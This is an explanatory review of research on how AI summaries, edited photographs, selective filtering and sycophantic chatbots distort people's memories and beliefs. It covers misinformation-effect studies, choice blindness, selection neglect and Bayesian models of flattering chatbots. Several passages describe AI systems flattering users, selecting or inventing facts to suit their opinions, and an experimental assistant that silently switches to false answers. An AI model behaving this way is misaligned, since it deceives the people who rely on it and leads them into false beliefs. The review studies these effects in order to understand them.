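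It is unsafe to assume that readers will catch an AI's most obvious errors. In 1979 Loftus reported that people who read a blatantly false detail were not misled by it. O'Donnell and Chan (2025), in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, repeated the study in two large experiments and could not reproduce this result. Loftus (2025), in the published comment *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*, acknowledges the failed replication and its implication that even blatant errors can have an influence.

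People can also notice a conflict and still accept the false information. A witness who remembers a stop sign but reads in a report that it was a yield sign can conclude that their memory is wrong. This is sometimes reasonable, since written records are often better than memory. The colleague might reason the same way about an AI's summary of a full recording.

### Warnings that come too late to help with reading

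Suppose nobody notices the error at the time, and the organisation later finds out that the summary was unreliable. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined 25 studies in which researchers warned people about misinformation only just before the memory test. Eight of the papers allow a direct comparison of memory for the original details with and without a warning:

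| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about details that the account had misreported | 51.5% | 63.3% |
| Correct about details that it had not misreported | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| Gap | 23.2 points | 8.1 points |

The warnings removed about two thirds of the gap. They might also have made people distrust accurate memories, but the fall of about 3 points in the second row was small enough to be due to chance.

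This result also bears on the dispute about lost memories. A warning just before the test comes too late to change how carefully people read the account, so it can only affect what they retrieve or decide to report. It could not have restored a detail that the account had erased, so at least some of the misled people must still have had something to retrieve.

Warning people that the account contained errors did not work reliably better than warning them that it might, and discrediting its author worked no better than other kinds of warning. Explaining the whole experiment, including why the researchers had planted false details, worked best and left no significant misinformation effect. However, only three studies tried this, and its advantage over other warnings was no longer clear under more cautious statistical assumptions. Blank and Launay suggest that people who understand the manipulation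 know to search their memory for two conflicting versions of a detail, and that the explanation may also make them more willing to cooperate.

Warning people before they read the account can change how they read it. In a 1982 experiment, people who received such a warning read more slowly and remembered the event more accurately. But Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) note in their review of the field, *The history of an idea*, that this protection fades over long delays. Wulff, Karanian and colleagues (2025), in *Timing of pre-retrieval warnings matters in reducing memory errors*, describe a body of research in which testing people's memory of the event before they read about it made them more suggestible, while the 2026 meta-analysis found no reliable effect of such tests in either direction. The colleague would do better to write down what happened than just to recall it, since she could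 then compare the summary with her notes instead of her memory.

Corrections can work even when the false memory is of a whole event. Ciara Greene and her colleagues at University College Dublin led participants to believe that they had got lost in a shopping mall as young children. According to Nautilus' *What Makes a Memory Real?* (2024), 52% came to believe it. Two to four weeks later, the researchers told participants the story was invented, and three days after that only 8% still believed it. Participants apparently still had the images but now regarded them as imagination. Some of the change may reflect a wish to agree with the researchers. The researchers also knew exactly which event was false, whereas people rarely know exactly what is false in an AI's summary of a meeting when nobody has checked the transcript.

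### Switching a person's own choice

In misinformation experiments, people have to remember something they saw only briefly. They might do better with their own decisions, especially ones they made a few seconds ago. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this with a conjuring trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces and asked which was more attractive. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter put both photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and sometimes asked why the participant had chosen it. Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs. On three of them, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face instead.

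Participants reported the switch at the time on about 13% of the switched trials. The figure rose to no more than 26% when it included those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. On most of the other trials, people explained why they had preferred the face in front of them. Some of their reasons could not have influenced the original choice, such as a liking for earrings when the woman they had chosen wore none. Johansson and colleagues named this *choice blindness*.

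Petter Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews with the participants afterwards had ruled out embarrassment about contradicting the experimenter as an explanation. The participants also overestimated their ability to notice a switch. In the interviews, 84% of those who had noticed nothing said that they would notice if somebody switched the photographs in an experiment like this.

A stronger objection is that the choices may not have mattered much to participants. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* reports that an independent panel found the two women in each pair equally attractive, so many participants may have had only a slight preference to forget. The same research group later had people taste jams and smell teas, then secretly swapped the samples. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the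 flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Larger differences therefore make swaps easier to detect, but by less than most people would guess. None of these choices had serious consequences, and people would probably be more careful about a job offer or a house.

Choice blindness involves more than failing to notice a switch, because giving reasons for the switched choice helps people adopt it. Suppose the colleague had argued for April at the meeting, but the summary lists her as supporting March. The experiments suggest that she might miss the error and even explain why March made sense. She would have some protection that the participants lacked, since she had worked out arguments for April and other people had heard them.

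### Finding the edit in a photograph

Edited photographs can also change what people remember. Loftus and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which researchers pasted childhood pictures of the participants into a photograph of a hot air balloon ride, and about half of the participants came to report memories of the ride. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, a 2017 study by Sophie Nightingale, Kimberley Wade and Derrick Watson, tested whether people can spot edited photographs. It is one of the few studies to measure separately whether people notice an edit and whether they can locate it.

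In one online study, 707 people viewed a mixture of original and edited photographs of ordinary scenes. Some edits smoothed a person's skin, others added or removed objects, and others created impossible shadows or angles. Participants said whether each photograph had been altered. If they said yes, they had to choose which of nine regions in a grid contained the alteration.

Roughly 60% of the judgments were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For someone with no bias towards either answer, this corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, less than half the first reader's in the earlier example of AI summaries. When people correctly recognised a photograph as edited, they picked the right region only about 45% of the time. Multiplying these two rates suggests that they both noticed and located the edit in between a quarter and a third of the altered photographs. A second experiment,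 with 659 people and new photographs, also found limited ability on both tasks.

Nightingale's participants knew that some photographs were edited and were looking for the edits, whereas Johansson's participants suspected nothing. Nightingale's results therefore show how well people detect edits when they try, and somebody glancing at a picture in the news would presumably notice less. But Nightingale's participants had never seen the originals, so they could look only for signs of editing within the picture, just as a person who missed a meeting can look only for oddities within the summary.

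People did better when an edit had disturbed more of the photograph's pixels. But the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it matters, since removing one small object can change what a photograph appears to prove, and heavy retouching of a sky may change nothing important. In text, too, replacing "liked" with "decided on" in a sentence about the March launch alters very little of the summary but would lead someone to book the advertising.

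## What a reader can work out from filtered information alone

A careful viewer can look for signs of editing in an altered photograph. But when an AI intermediary only leaves things out, every sentence the reader sees can be true, and the evidence of distortion is in the material it omitted. How much she can infer without that material can partly be calculated.

### A filter that leaves no trace

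Suppose a company sends a trial product to customers, and a manager reads their reports through an AI assistant. Of all the reports, 60% are positive if the product is good and 40% if it is bad. The manager thinks the product is equally likely to be good or bad. The assistant passes on every positive report but only a third of the negative ones, and she does not know how many it withheld. She sees eight positive reports and four negative ones.

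If she ignores the filter, each positive report multiplies the odds that the product is good by 60/40, or 1.5, and each negative report divides them by 1.5. The four extra positive reports bring the odds to 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, so she is 84% sure the product is good.

To allow for the filter, she has to work out what would reach her in each case. Out of 100 reports on a good product, she would see all 60 positive ones and about 13 of the 40 negative ones, so 82% of what she saw would be positive. With a bad product, she would see 40 positive and 20 negative reports, or 67% positive, the same share as in the reports she received. The odds that the product is good are now (0.818/0.667)⁸ × (0.182/0.333)⁴, or about 0.46 to 1, which is a probability of 31%. If she also learned that the assistant had withheld eight reports, she would know that 12 of the 20 customers had complained, and the probability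 would fall to about 16%.

She can make these corrections only if she knows about the filter, and she cannot discover it from the reports. If p is the positive share of all reports and r is the fraction of negative reports that get through, the positive share she sees is p/(p + r(1 − p)). Many combinations give the same result:

| Positive share of all reports | Negative reports passed on | Positive share the reader sees |
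|---|---|---|
| 67% | All | 67% |
| 50% | One in 2 | 67% |
| 40% | One in 3 | 67% |
| 10% | One in 18 | 67% |

If the reports are independent, all four sources produce the same stream, so her d′ for telling them apart is 0. Reading more reports would only let her estimate the 67% more precisely. The output also contains no wrong sentence for her to locate.

The manager can tell the rows apart only with outside information. She has a little, since she believes that even a good product gets only 60% positive reports. A long run at 67% should make her suspicious, but she would need roughly 300 reports before the evidence favoured a filter over an unfiltered good product by 20 to 1. Knowing the number of complaints or reading some of the original reports would help her much sooner.

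Real text is sometimes easier to judge, because a clumsy omission can leave a gap. If the March summary had mentioned the agreement to return to the question a week later, a reader might have wondered why a settled question needed another meeting. But a system that rewrites its sources can hide such gaps, as it did here by also leaving out the agreement.

### When people know about the filter

Economists use the term *selection neglect* for treating a filtered sample of evidence as if it were complete. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people do this even when they know exactly how the filter works. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average accurately. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining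 number on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Like a sycophantic AI, it selected evidence to suit the participant's stated opinion. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting.

In one task, the first number was 150 and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. The average of these four is 130. But the two missing numbers must both be below 100, so they are 70 on average, and the best estimate is 110. A control group saw the same four numbers and a 70 in place of each missing one. Their median answer was 110, compared with 120 for participants facing the filter.

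Across eight tasks, the 74 participants facing the filter were, as a group, roughly halfway between the correct answer and the answer that ignored the missing numbers. But few individuals were consistently halfway. Only about half of the participants in the filtered conditions used a recognisable method, and 87% of these either corrected fully for the filter or did not correct at all. Everyone knew that the filter existed and which way it skewed the numbers, so the errors came from failing to correct for a distortion they already knew about.

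Most participants could do the necessary arithmetic. Almost 80% answered correctly when Enke asked them directly for the average of numbers drawn only from above or below 100. He concludes that for many of them the missing numbers never came to mind. He supports this with the finding that neglect was just as high when the computer withheld numbers at random, which leaves no bias to correct for. Harder arithmetic on the visible numbers increased neglect, even though the hidden numbers were no harder to work out. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown reduced average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is full correction and 1 is none. Feedback on six earlier tasks made no difference.

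Users of AI rarely know the rule by which a system selects information. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, varied how much people knew about it. Each student had a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds the computer drew five balls, showed all the red ones and showed each blue one with a probability of only 10%. The student then guessed how many balls in the urn were red. This filter is so strong that even an urn with 10 red balls would, on average, put more red balls than blue on the screen. There were 62 students in each condition:

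| What students knew about the filter | Guesses of 60 red balls |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% |
| That some draws were hidden, but not which | 53.1% |
| Nothing | 56.6% |

A third of urns should contain 60 red balls, and by that benchmark students who knew the rule showed no sign of neglect. Knowing only that something was missing helped very little. Students in the two less informed groups also had a clue like the manager's, because they knew that no urn was more than 60% red but often saw almost only red balls. Yet they grew more confident from round to round and were as confident as the students who knew the rule. More reflective students applied the naive method more consistently, which made their estimates worse. López-Pérez and colleagues ran each condition in a single session, so differences between sessions may have contributed to the gap.

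Their students corrected for a known filter but many of Enke's participants did not, probably because choosing between three urns is easier than adjusting an average. In Enke's simplest version, which had only two possible numbers, the median participant showed no neglect of the filter. People seem able to correct for a filter if they know exactly how it works and the calculation is easy, but users of an AI summary usually have neither advantage.

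In these experiments a computer applied a fixed rule, but if a person with something to gain chooses what to withhold, their silence is informative. Suppose a seller knows that a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 and can either prove it or say nothing. If buyers assume that silence means average quality, sellers of 4s and 5s will speak up. Silence then suggests an average of 2, so sellers of 3s will speak up too, and so on until only sellers of 1s stay silent. Buyers who assume that silence means the lowest quality would therefore lose nothing if sellers were allowed to withhold information.

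*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this theory in the laboratory. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The senders' expectations about the receivers were accurate on average, so they had good reason to withhold. Feedback helped here but not in Enke's experiment, perhaps because Enke gave so little of it. A user who never learns what a summary left out gets no such feedback.

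People make similar errors when other people's decisions filter what they see. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' results, and the neglect was stronger when those others were sophisticated. This may be because skilled investors avoid bad projects, so their visible results make investing look safer than it is.

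### Models of a sycophantic AI

A sycophantic chatbot slants its filter to suit each user. Two groups have modelled how this affects a Bayesian user, one who revises her beliefs by the rules of probability, as in the customer reports example.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) assume that the user picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely she thinks each one is, and states it to the chatbot. The chatbot then produces an example of what she would see if that hypothesis were true. She mistakes it for independent evidence from the world.

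Suppose the manager from the earlier example starts again at 50% and tells such a chatbot that the product is good. It gives her a report typical of a good product, which has a 60% chance of being positive. A positive report raises her belief to 60% and a negative one lowers it to 40%, so on average she moves to 52%. If she had said that the product was bad, she would have moved to 48% on average. The average over both cases is still 50%, whatever the product is really like. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any set of hypotheses. But individual users become surer with each exchange. Of many managers who start at 50%, about half would eventually be certain that the product is good and half that it is bad, and none would have learned anything about it.

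In this model, the user could never detect the chatbot's distortion from the replies alone. Her own beliefs determine how often each kind of reply appears, so the replies follow the pattern she would expect from an honest source. The only clue is that they tend to match what she has just said, and she loses even this once she is certain and always says the same thing, because she has no contrasting cases to compare. If she knew how the chatbot worked, she would ignore it and stay at 50%. Batista and Griffiths also ran an experiment with 557 people, and the results fit their prediction that agreeable feedback raises confidence without helping people find the truth.

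*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a chatbot that gives some honest replies. Its user is unsure whether, for example, vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, again chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. The chatbot then looks up two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. In an impartial reply, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. In a sycophantic reply, it makes whichever claim about one of them best supports her opinion, true or false. The probability of a sycophantic reply, written π, stays fixed throughout the conversation.

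Suppose that vaccines are safe, and that a user who thinks there is a 50% chance they are dangerous voices a doubt. If she assumes that the chatbot is impartial, a claim from it that suggests danger raises her estimate to 60%. She is now more likely to voice the same doubt again, and another such claim raises her estimate to 69%. Once she has heard 12 more claims for danger than for safety, she is over 99% sure of a falsehood, which Chandra and colleagues call a "catastrophic delusional spiral". They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of several values of π. These spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot but significantly more common even when π was 0.1, and they occurred in half of conversations when π was 1.

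Stopping the chatbot from inventing facts reduces the problem but does not remove it. When the user voices a doubt, a truthful sycophant can support it if at least one of its two facts points to danger. The probability of this is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, whereas an impartial chatbot would mention such a fact only 40% of the time. A user who is more than about 71% sure of danger will therefore hear, on average, more evidence for danger than for safety, all of it true. With no limit on the number of rounds, about 15% of users would at some point become 99% sure of danger if every reply were sycophantic, compared with less than 1% if every reply were impartial.

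### When the user knows about sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues also model an informed user, who knows how the chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it is sycophantic. She starts out thinking that every value of π is equally likely, and she revises this estimate along with her belief about vaccines. The table follows users who are at 50% and have just voiced a doubt:

| User | Chatbot when sycophantic | Belief in danger if the reply agrees | Belief in danger if the reply disagrees |
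|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Either kind | 60% | 40% |
| Informed | May invent facts | 53% | 40% |
| Informed | Selects true facts | 58% | 37% |

The informed user gives little weight to agreement from a chatbot that may invent facts, because it could have agreed whatever the facts were. A truthful sycophant can agree only if it has a suitable fact, so its agreement is better evidence and she reasonably gives it more weight. The truthful sycophant is also harder to detect, since one agreeing reply raises her average estimate of π from 50% to only 53%, compared with 56% if the chatbot may invent facts.

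This helps explain a surprising result in the simulations. Informed users had far fewer catastrophic spirals than naive ones, but truthful sycophants caused more of them than inventive ones did. With inventive sycophants, the rate was above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5 and declined from 0.6 upwards, because frequent flattery was easy to detect. Users who detected it mostly stayed near 50%, so they avoided the false belief but did not learn the truth.

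Chandra and colleagues compare this to "Bayesian persuasion", in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without further evidence, the judge would convict no one. If the prosecutor orders a test that flags all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, the judge will convict the 60% of defendants who are flagged, correctly believing that half of them are guilty.

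### What depends on the assumptions

The large effects in the model come from the naive user's false belief that the chatbot is impartial, though the paper's title could suggest that perfect reasoning gives little protection. A user who understands the chatbot correctly and starts from even odds has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of something false, averaged over the values of π that she initially thought equally likely. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining increases can be small, but reply that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is a fair point about public health, but it does not show that informed users are generally helpless.

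They also treat their ideal reasoners as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. This is doubtful for the naive user, who takes every reply at face value. A stubborn person who gives a chatbot's replies little weight reasons less well by Bayesian standards but is harder to mislead. But the informed user knows every detail of the chatbot's strategy, while the students who knew only that some draws were hidden did hardly better than those who knew nothing. A general warning that chatbots flatter people would probably leave real users closer to the naive user than to the informed one.

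Whether a little sycophancy does harm also depends on the model. Chandra and colleagues find an effect on naive users at every nonzero level of sycophancy they tested, but Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, find that sycophantic feedback amplifies a user's initial view once it passes a critical threshold. Batista and Griffiths conclude that users make no progress at all, but this holds only if the chatbot always follows the user's hypothesis, since even occasional honest replies would carry some information about the world. All the spirals also require users to reveal what they think. A user who asks a neutral question gives the chatbot less to agree with, unless it can infer her opinion from earlier messages.

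In both Bayesian models, the user hears about the world only through the chatbot. If a naive user who was nearly certain of danger also got one unbiased fact from elsewhere for every reply from a chatbot that always selects true facts to suit her, she would still drift slightly towards the false belief. By Chandra and colleagues' probabilities, 64% of the replies would point to danger and 36% to safety, a gap of 28 percentage points, while 60% of the outside facts would point to safety and 40% to danger, a gap of 20. With two outside facts per reply, she would drift back towards the truth, even if she never noticed that the chatbot was flattering her.

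## Experiments in which AI altered what people had seen or read

The users in these models learned about the world only through the chatbot or another outside source. People who have seen an event can also compare an AI's account with their own memory. Several recent experiments test how much that memory protects them.

### A summary that named the wrong sign

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, repeated the 1978 stop-sign experiment with an AI-generated summary in place of the questionnaire. Their 331 participants watched a 25-second animated clip in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. The junction had a stop sign in one version of the clip and a yield sign in the other. Between 24 and 48 hours later, participants read a summary of the clip and answered 12 two-choice questions about what they had seen. Of those whose summary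 matched the clip, 83.6% chose the correct sign, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the other sign. Across all participants, 96.6% correctly remembered whether the clip took place by day or by night, so they had not forgotten the clip as a whole.

According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers planted the errors themselves. They took AI-written summaries and replaced the sentences about details that differed between the two clips with AI-written text from other summaries. The experiment therefore measures how a specific, plausible error affects a reader's memory, not how often an AI would confuse the two signs.

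A score below 50% on a two-choice question suggests more than forgetting. People who had forgotten the sign and guessed would be right half the time, and anyone who still remembered it would raise the score. For the score to fall to 44.8%, more people must have followed the text than relied on what they had seen. But the margin is small. If the misled group was about half of the sample, pure guessing would produce a score at least this far from 50% nearly one time in five. The 39-point gap between the two groups is much stronger evidence because it is far too large to be due to chance.

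That gap still overstates the harm, as it did in 1978, because an accurate summary reminds people of the right sign. A simple calculation gives some idea of how much. Suppose that a fraction t of each group chose whatever sign the summary named, and that the others answered from memory and were right with probability q:

Accurate summary: t + (1 − t)q = 0.836

Misleading summary: (1 − t)q = 0.448

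This makes t about 39% and q about 73%. If the people who followed the text would otherwise have remembered the sign as well as the others did, a group with no summary would have scored 73%, so the misleading summary lowered the score by 28 points. If they had forgotten the sign and would otherwise have guessed, a group with no summary would have scored 64%, so the summary lowered the score by 19 points. Both are large effects for one wrong detail, and the smaller is close to the 20 points in Loftus's second experiment.

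Under the second assumption, nobody lost a memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection therefore applies here too, because the test offered the sign from the misleading summary as one of the two answers. The experiment cannot show that the summaries rewrote people's memories, although news coverage has described them as doing so.

Nor do the scores, which measure resistance, reveal how many people noticed the conflict. Some may have noticed it and trusted the summary anyway.

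The researchers also told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that the misleading text distorted memory equally in both cases, and that neither trust in AI nor familiarity with it made a difference. Similarly, in an earlier experiment, a social robot that gave people incorrect information before a memory test influenced them about as much as a human did.

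### What the unedited summaries got wrong

In a separate analysis, Sim, Eiger and Kohno examined the errors that AI systems make on their own. They gave the two clips to ChatGPT-5.5 and to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025, and asked each model for five summaries of each clip. They asked for factual, neutral summaries of at least 300 words, with no speculation.

Each of the 20 summaries contained between seven and 21 mistakes. According to SmarterArticles, 13 contained what the researchers classed as critical inaccuracies, and 12 added things that were not in the clip, such as extra vehicles or pedestrians. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details. Nineteen of the 20 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The prompt set a minimum length but no maximum, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

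This test was very small. The two clips are almost identical, so the 20 summaries are repeated attempts at one animated scene by two models using one prompt. Both models failed badly on this scene, but the results do not establish an error rate for AI summaries of video in general, and newer models may do better.

The analysis also supports the memory experiment less than it might seem to, because the most serious error in the unedited summaries was an omission, while the researchers tested the effect of an alteration. Someone who reads about a yield sign can choose that false detail in the test, but a summary that omits the collision gives its reader no false detail to choose. She may well remember the collision anyway, since it was the main event. To measure the effect of the omission, researchers could ask people to describe the clip in their own words and count how many leave out the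 collision.

This matters especially for the police. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* that generative AI increasingly writes police incident reports, and that its errors may harm legal processes. An officer is supposed to catch these errors when she reads the draft before signing it. If the draft has already influenced what she remembers, her approval is weaker evidence of the report's accuracy than it appears to be.

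### Edited photographs and videos

Photographs may be no safer than written summaries as an aid to memory, because phones now edit them. Some cameras combine the best parts of several shots or remove unwanted people from the background. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, tested how such edits affect people's memory of the original picture.

The researchers showed 200 people 24 images, gave them an unrelated task, and then showed them a second set. Fifty people saw the same images again. Another 50 saw versions that an AI had edited, for example to add soldiers to a scene, remove visible effects of climate change or alter someone's appearance. The other two groups saw short AI-generated videos, one group's made from the original images and the other's from the edited ones.

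Edited material increased false memories of the original images. Videos made from edited images had the strongest effect. People who saw them had 2.05 times as many false memories as the control group, which saw the originals twice, and were 1.19 times as confident in their false memories. When the edit had changed a person, 45.3% of the memories reported by the video group were false. Edits to the surroundings caused the largest relative increase, to 2.2 times the control group's rate.

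The control group also misremembered pictures, although nobody had edited them. Given the ratio of 2.05, about 49 of every 100 false memories in the worst-affected group would probably have occurred without the editing. Someone who learns that her photographs were edited therefore cannot assume that the editing caused a particular mistake.

Unlike the participants in Nightingale's study, these people had seen the originals and could have compared the two versions. Their false memories suggest that many did not, but this evidence is indirect, because some people may have remembered both versions and lost track of which came first. Asking after each image whether anything had changed would have measured detection directly.

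Scepticism and familiarity with AI filters were not significantly related to the number of false memories. This agrees with the finding about trust in AI in the experiment with the two signs. A general attitude to AI seems to do little to help people judge whether a particular tree or soldier was in the original.

Outside the laboratory, people may have no original to compare with an edited photograph. Pataranutaporn and colleagues give the example of a camera that automatically removes bystanders and keeps no unedited copy. If the photograph later becomes relevant to a crime, the person who took it may testify that nobody else was there, and the photograph would support a memory that it may have created.

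### Misleading conversations

A chatbot can introduce a false detail by asking about it. In the experiment behind *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people watched a video of an armed robbery and then answered questions about it. Some got questions with a false assumption, such as whether there was a security camera near where the robbers had parked their car, even though the robbers had no car. The 1978 question about the Datsun took the sign for granted in the same way.

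About a third of the people who got misleading questions later remembered the robbers arriving by car, and the false memory was still there a week later, according to Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*. Some participants answered the questions in writing and others answered a chatbot, so the researchers could separate the effect of the wording from that of the conversation. They found that the chatbot made the problem of false memories worse.

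In this experiment, too, the evidence that people failed to notice came from what they remembered. But in an interview, researchers can observe people noticing as it happens. A witness who replies "what car?" has identified the false assumption before anyone has asked her whether something was wrong. Researchers could count such replies in the transcripts and check whether the witnesses who objected were the ones who later remembered the robbery correctly.

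*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same research group, then compared a misleading conversation with a misleading summary. The 180 participants first read an article. Four groups then either read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, and the AI either was honest or included false information. A fifth group did neither.

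The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. People who had read the misleading summary had slightly more than the control group, but according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This seems to contradict the large effect of the summary in the experiment with the two signs. Sample size probably explains part of the discrepancy. If the 180 people were spread evenly over the five conditions, each had 36, and comparing two groups of that size would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation nearly half the time. An effect was also easier to find in Sim, Eiger and Kohno's experiment, because they asked about one detail that their summaries directly contradicted and compared the misled readers with people who had just been reminded of the answer by an accurate summary.

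It is less clear why a conversation would mislead people more than a summary. One possible reason is that someone in a conversation has to respond, and may repeat a false detail in her own words or build an argument on it, while a reader can skim past it. In the choice blindness experiments, giving reasons for a switched choice helped people adopt it, and responding to a false detail could have a similar effect. But the conversation may also have repeated the false details more often or made them more prominent. To find out, researchers would have to compare a summary and a conversation that present the same false details the same number of times.

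People who had talked to the misleading chatbot were also less confident in their memories than any other group, including memories that were correct. The edited videos had the opposite effect. One possible explanation is that people half noticed the conflict between the chatbot and the article but couldn't tell which details were wrong, so they doubted their accurate memories too. That would protect them poorly, because it would give them no reason to doubt the false details more than the true ones.

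### False answers that people could check

In all of these experiments, participants could no longer consult the original when they encountered the distortion. Users of AI can often, in principle, go back to the source. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, gave 917 people that option and recorded whether they used it.

Participants answered questions about videos on the Louvre robbery of 2025, the history of the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submarine. They had three rounds of three questions, and the videos were on the screen throughout. Some people had only the videos. Others could also ask an AI assistant that had access to the videos, and for some of these people the assistant began to give plausible but false answers in the third round, without any announcement. The researchers recorded whether each person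 had watched more than half of the passage that contained the answer. For the longer videos, which lasted between one and five minutes, the share of correct answers was roughly as follows:

| | Watched the relevant passage | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Deceptive assistant | 81% | 20% |

The helpful assistant did help people, especially those who skipped the video, so relying on it was reasonable. The deceptive assistant had been just as accurate for two rounds. When it changed, 60% of the answers about the longer videos came from people who had not watched the relevant passage. Combining the results for people who had and had not watched it gives an overall accuracy of about 44%.

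The 20% accuracy also gives an estimate of how often people accepted the false answers. Suppose that people who ignored the assistant would have been right 50% of the time, like people with no AI, and that people who copied it would have been right 10% of the time, since more than 90% of its answers in that round were false. An accuracy of 20% then means that about three quarters of the answers were copied.

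Among people who watched the passage, the deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by only about five points for the longer videos and nine for the short ones. Some of them probably caught the assistant's errors, but anyone who found the answer in the video could answer correctly without asking the assistant or detecting an error. Participants also chose whether to watch, so those who did may have been more careful in other ways. The result shows that people who consulted the source were mostly safe from the deception, but it doesn't show that making everyone consult it would have the same effect.

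Møller and colleagues inferred over-reliance from wrong answers and did not directly measure whether participants noticed the deception. However, the participants' confidence ratings make widespread suspicion unlikely. Participants rated their confidence after each answer on a five-point scale, and the average stayed at around 4.5. Confidence was slightly lower when people had not watched the passage, but the deceptive assistant barely changed it, so the ratings would not have revealed which answers were wrong. If many people had sensed that the assistant's answers had become unreliable, their ratings should have fallen in the third round.

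*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) measures acceptance of errors more finely. Participants wrote a summary of an article with help from a language model that had altered some of the facts. The researchers measured the share of the model's altered facts that appeared in the summaries. In another task, people planned a trip to Copenhagen, and the model would give plausible justifications for its false recommendations if asked.

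This method can reveal differences between people that a single question would miss. If a model introduces ten errors and a participant repeats four in her summary, she scores 40%. But she may have left out the other six because they seemed unimportant, not because she noticed they were false. A participant who writes a shorter summary will also repeat fewer errors, however carelessly she reads. Asking participants to mark any sentence they believe is false would distinguish the errors they caught from those they merely left out. It would also show how often they mistake true sentences for false ones, which the share of repeated errors cannot measure.

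### Forgetting what came from the AI

A person who missed an AI's error at the time could still discount it later if she remembered that it came from the AI. But working with a chatbot may weaken the cues people use to remember where information came from, a process called source monitoring. Zhou and colleagues (2026) list investigative reports and eyewitness statements among the documents that people now write with help from language models. A witness who prepares her statement this way may later have to say which details she supplied herself.

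Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested how well people remember whether their ideas and wording came from working with an AI. They asked 184 participants for five ideas on how to solve each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean. Participants used a chatbot for some problems and worked alone on others. They then wrote a sentence explaining each idea, again with or without the chatbot. A week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea had come from them alone or from working with the AI, and then answered the same question about the wording.

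People correctly identified the source of 92.4% of the ideas when they had done everything themselves, but only 37.7% when the idea had come from working with the chatbot and they had written the sentence alone. This is a 95% drop in the odds of a correct answer, from about 12 to 1 to about 0.6 to 1. The odds dropped by 86% when the idea was their own and the chatbot helped with the sentence. People were more accurate when they used the chatbot for both steps than when they used it for only one, but still less accurate than when they didn't use it at all.

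Participants correctly attributed 37.7% of the chatbot's ideas, which is worse than guessing between two sources, and claimed the other 62.3% as their own. The drop from 92.4% accuracy on their own ideas overstates how much they had forgotten, because someone who answers "mine" whenever she is in doubt will score very well on her own ideas and very badly on the chatbot's. Their d′, which measures how well they could tell the two sources apart regardless of any bias towards one answer, was 1.43 − 0.31, or about 1.1. Without that bias, they would have been right about 71% of the time for both kinds of idea, so they still had some memory of the source but were strongly inclined to answer "mine".

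Traces of mental effort, one of the cues in the source monitoring framework, may explain why. Someone who takes an idea from a chatbot and then works out how to explain it will remember the effort, and may associate it with the idea as well as the wording. A participant's claim to an idea in the "with AI" condition could also be partly true, because participants could adapt the chatbot's suggestions or combine them with their own thoughts.

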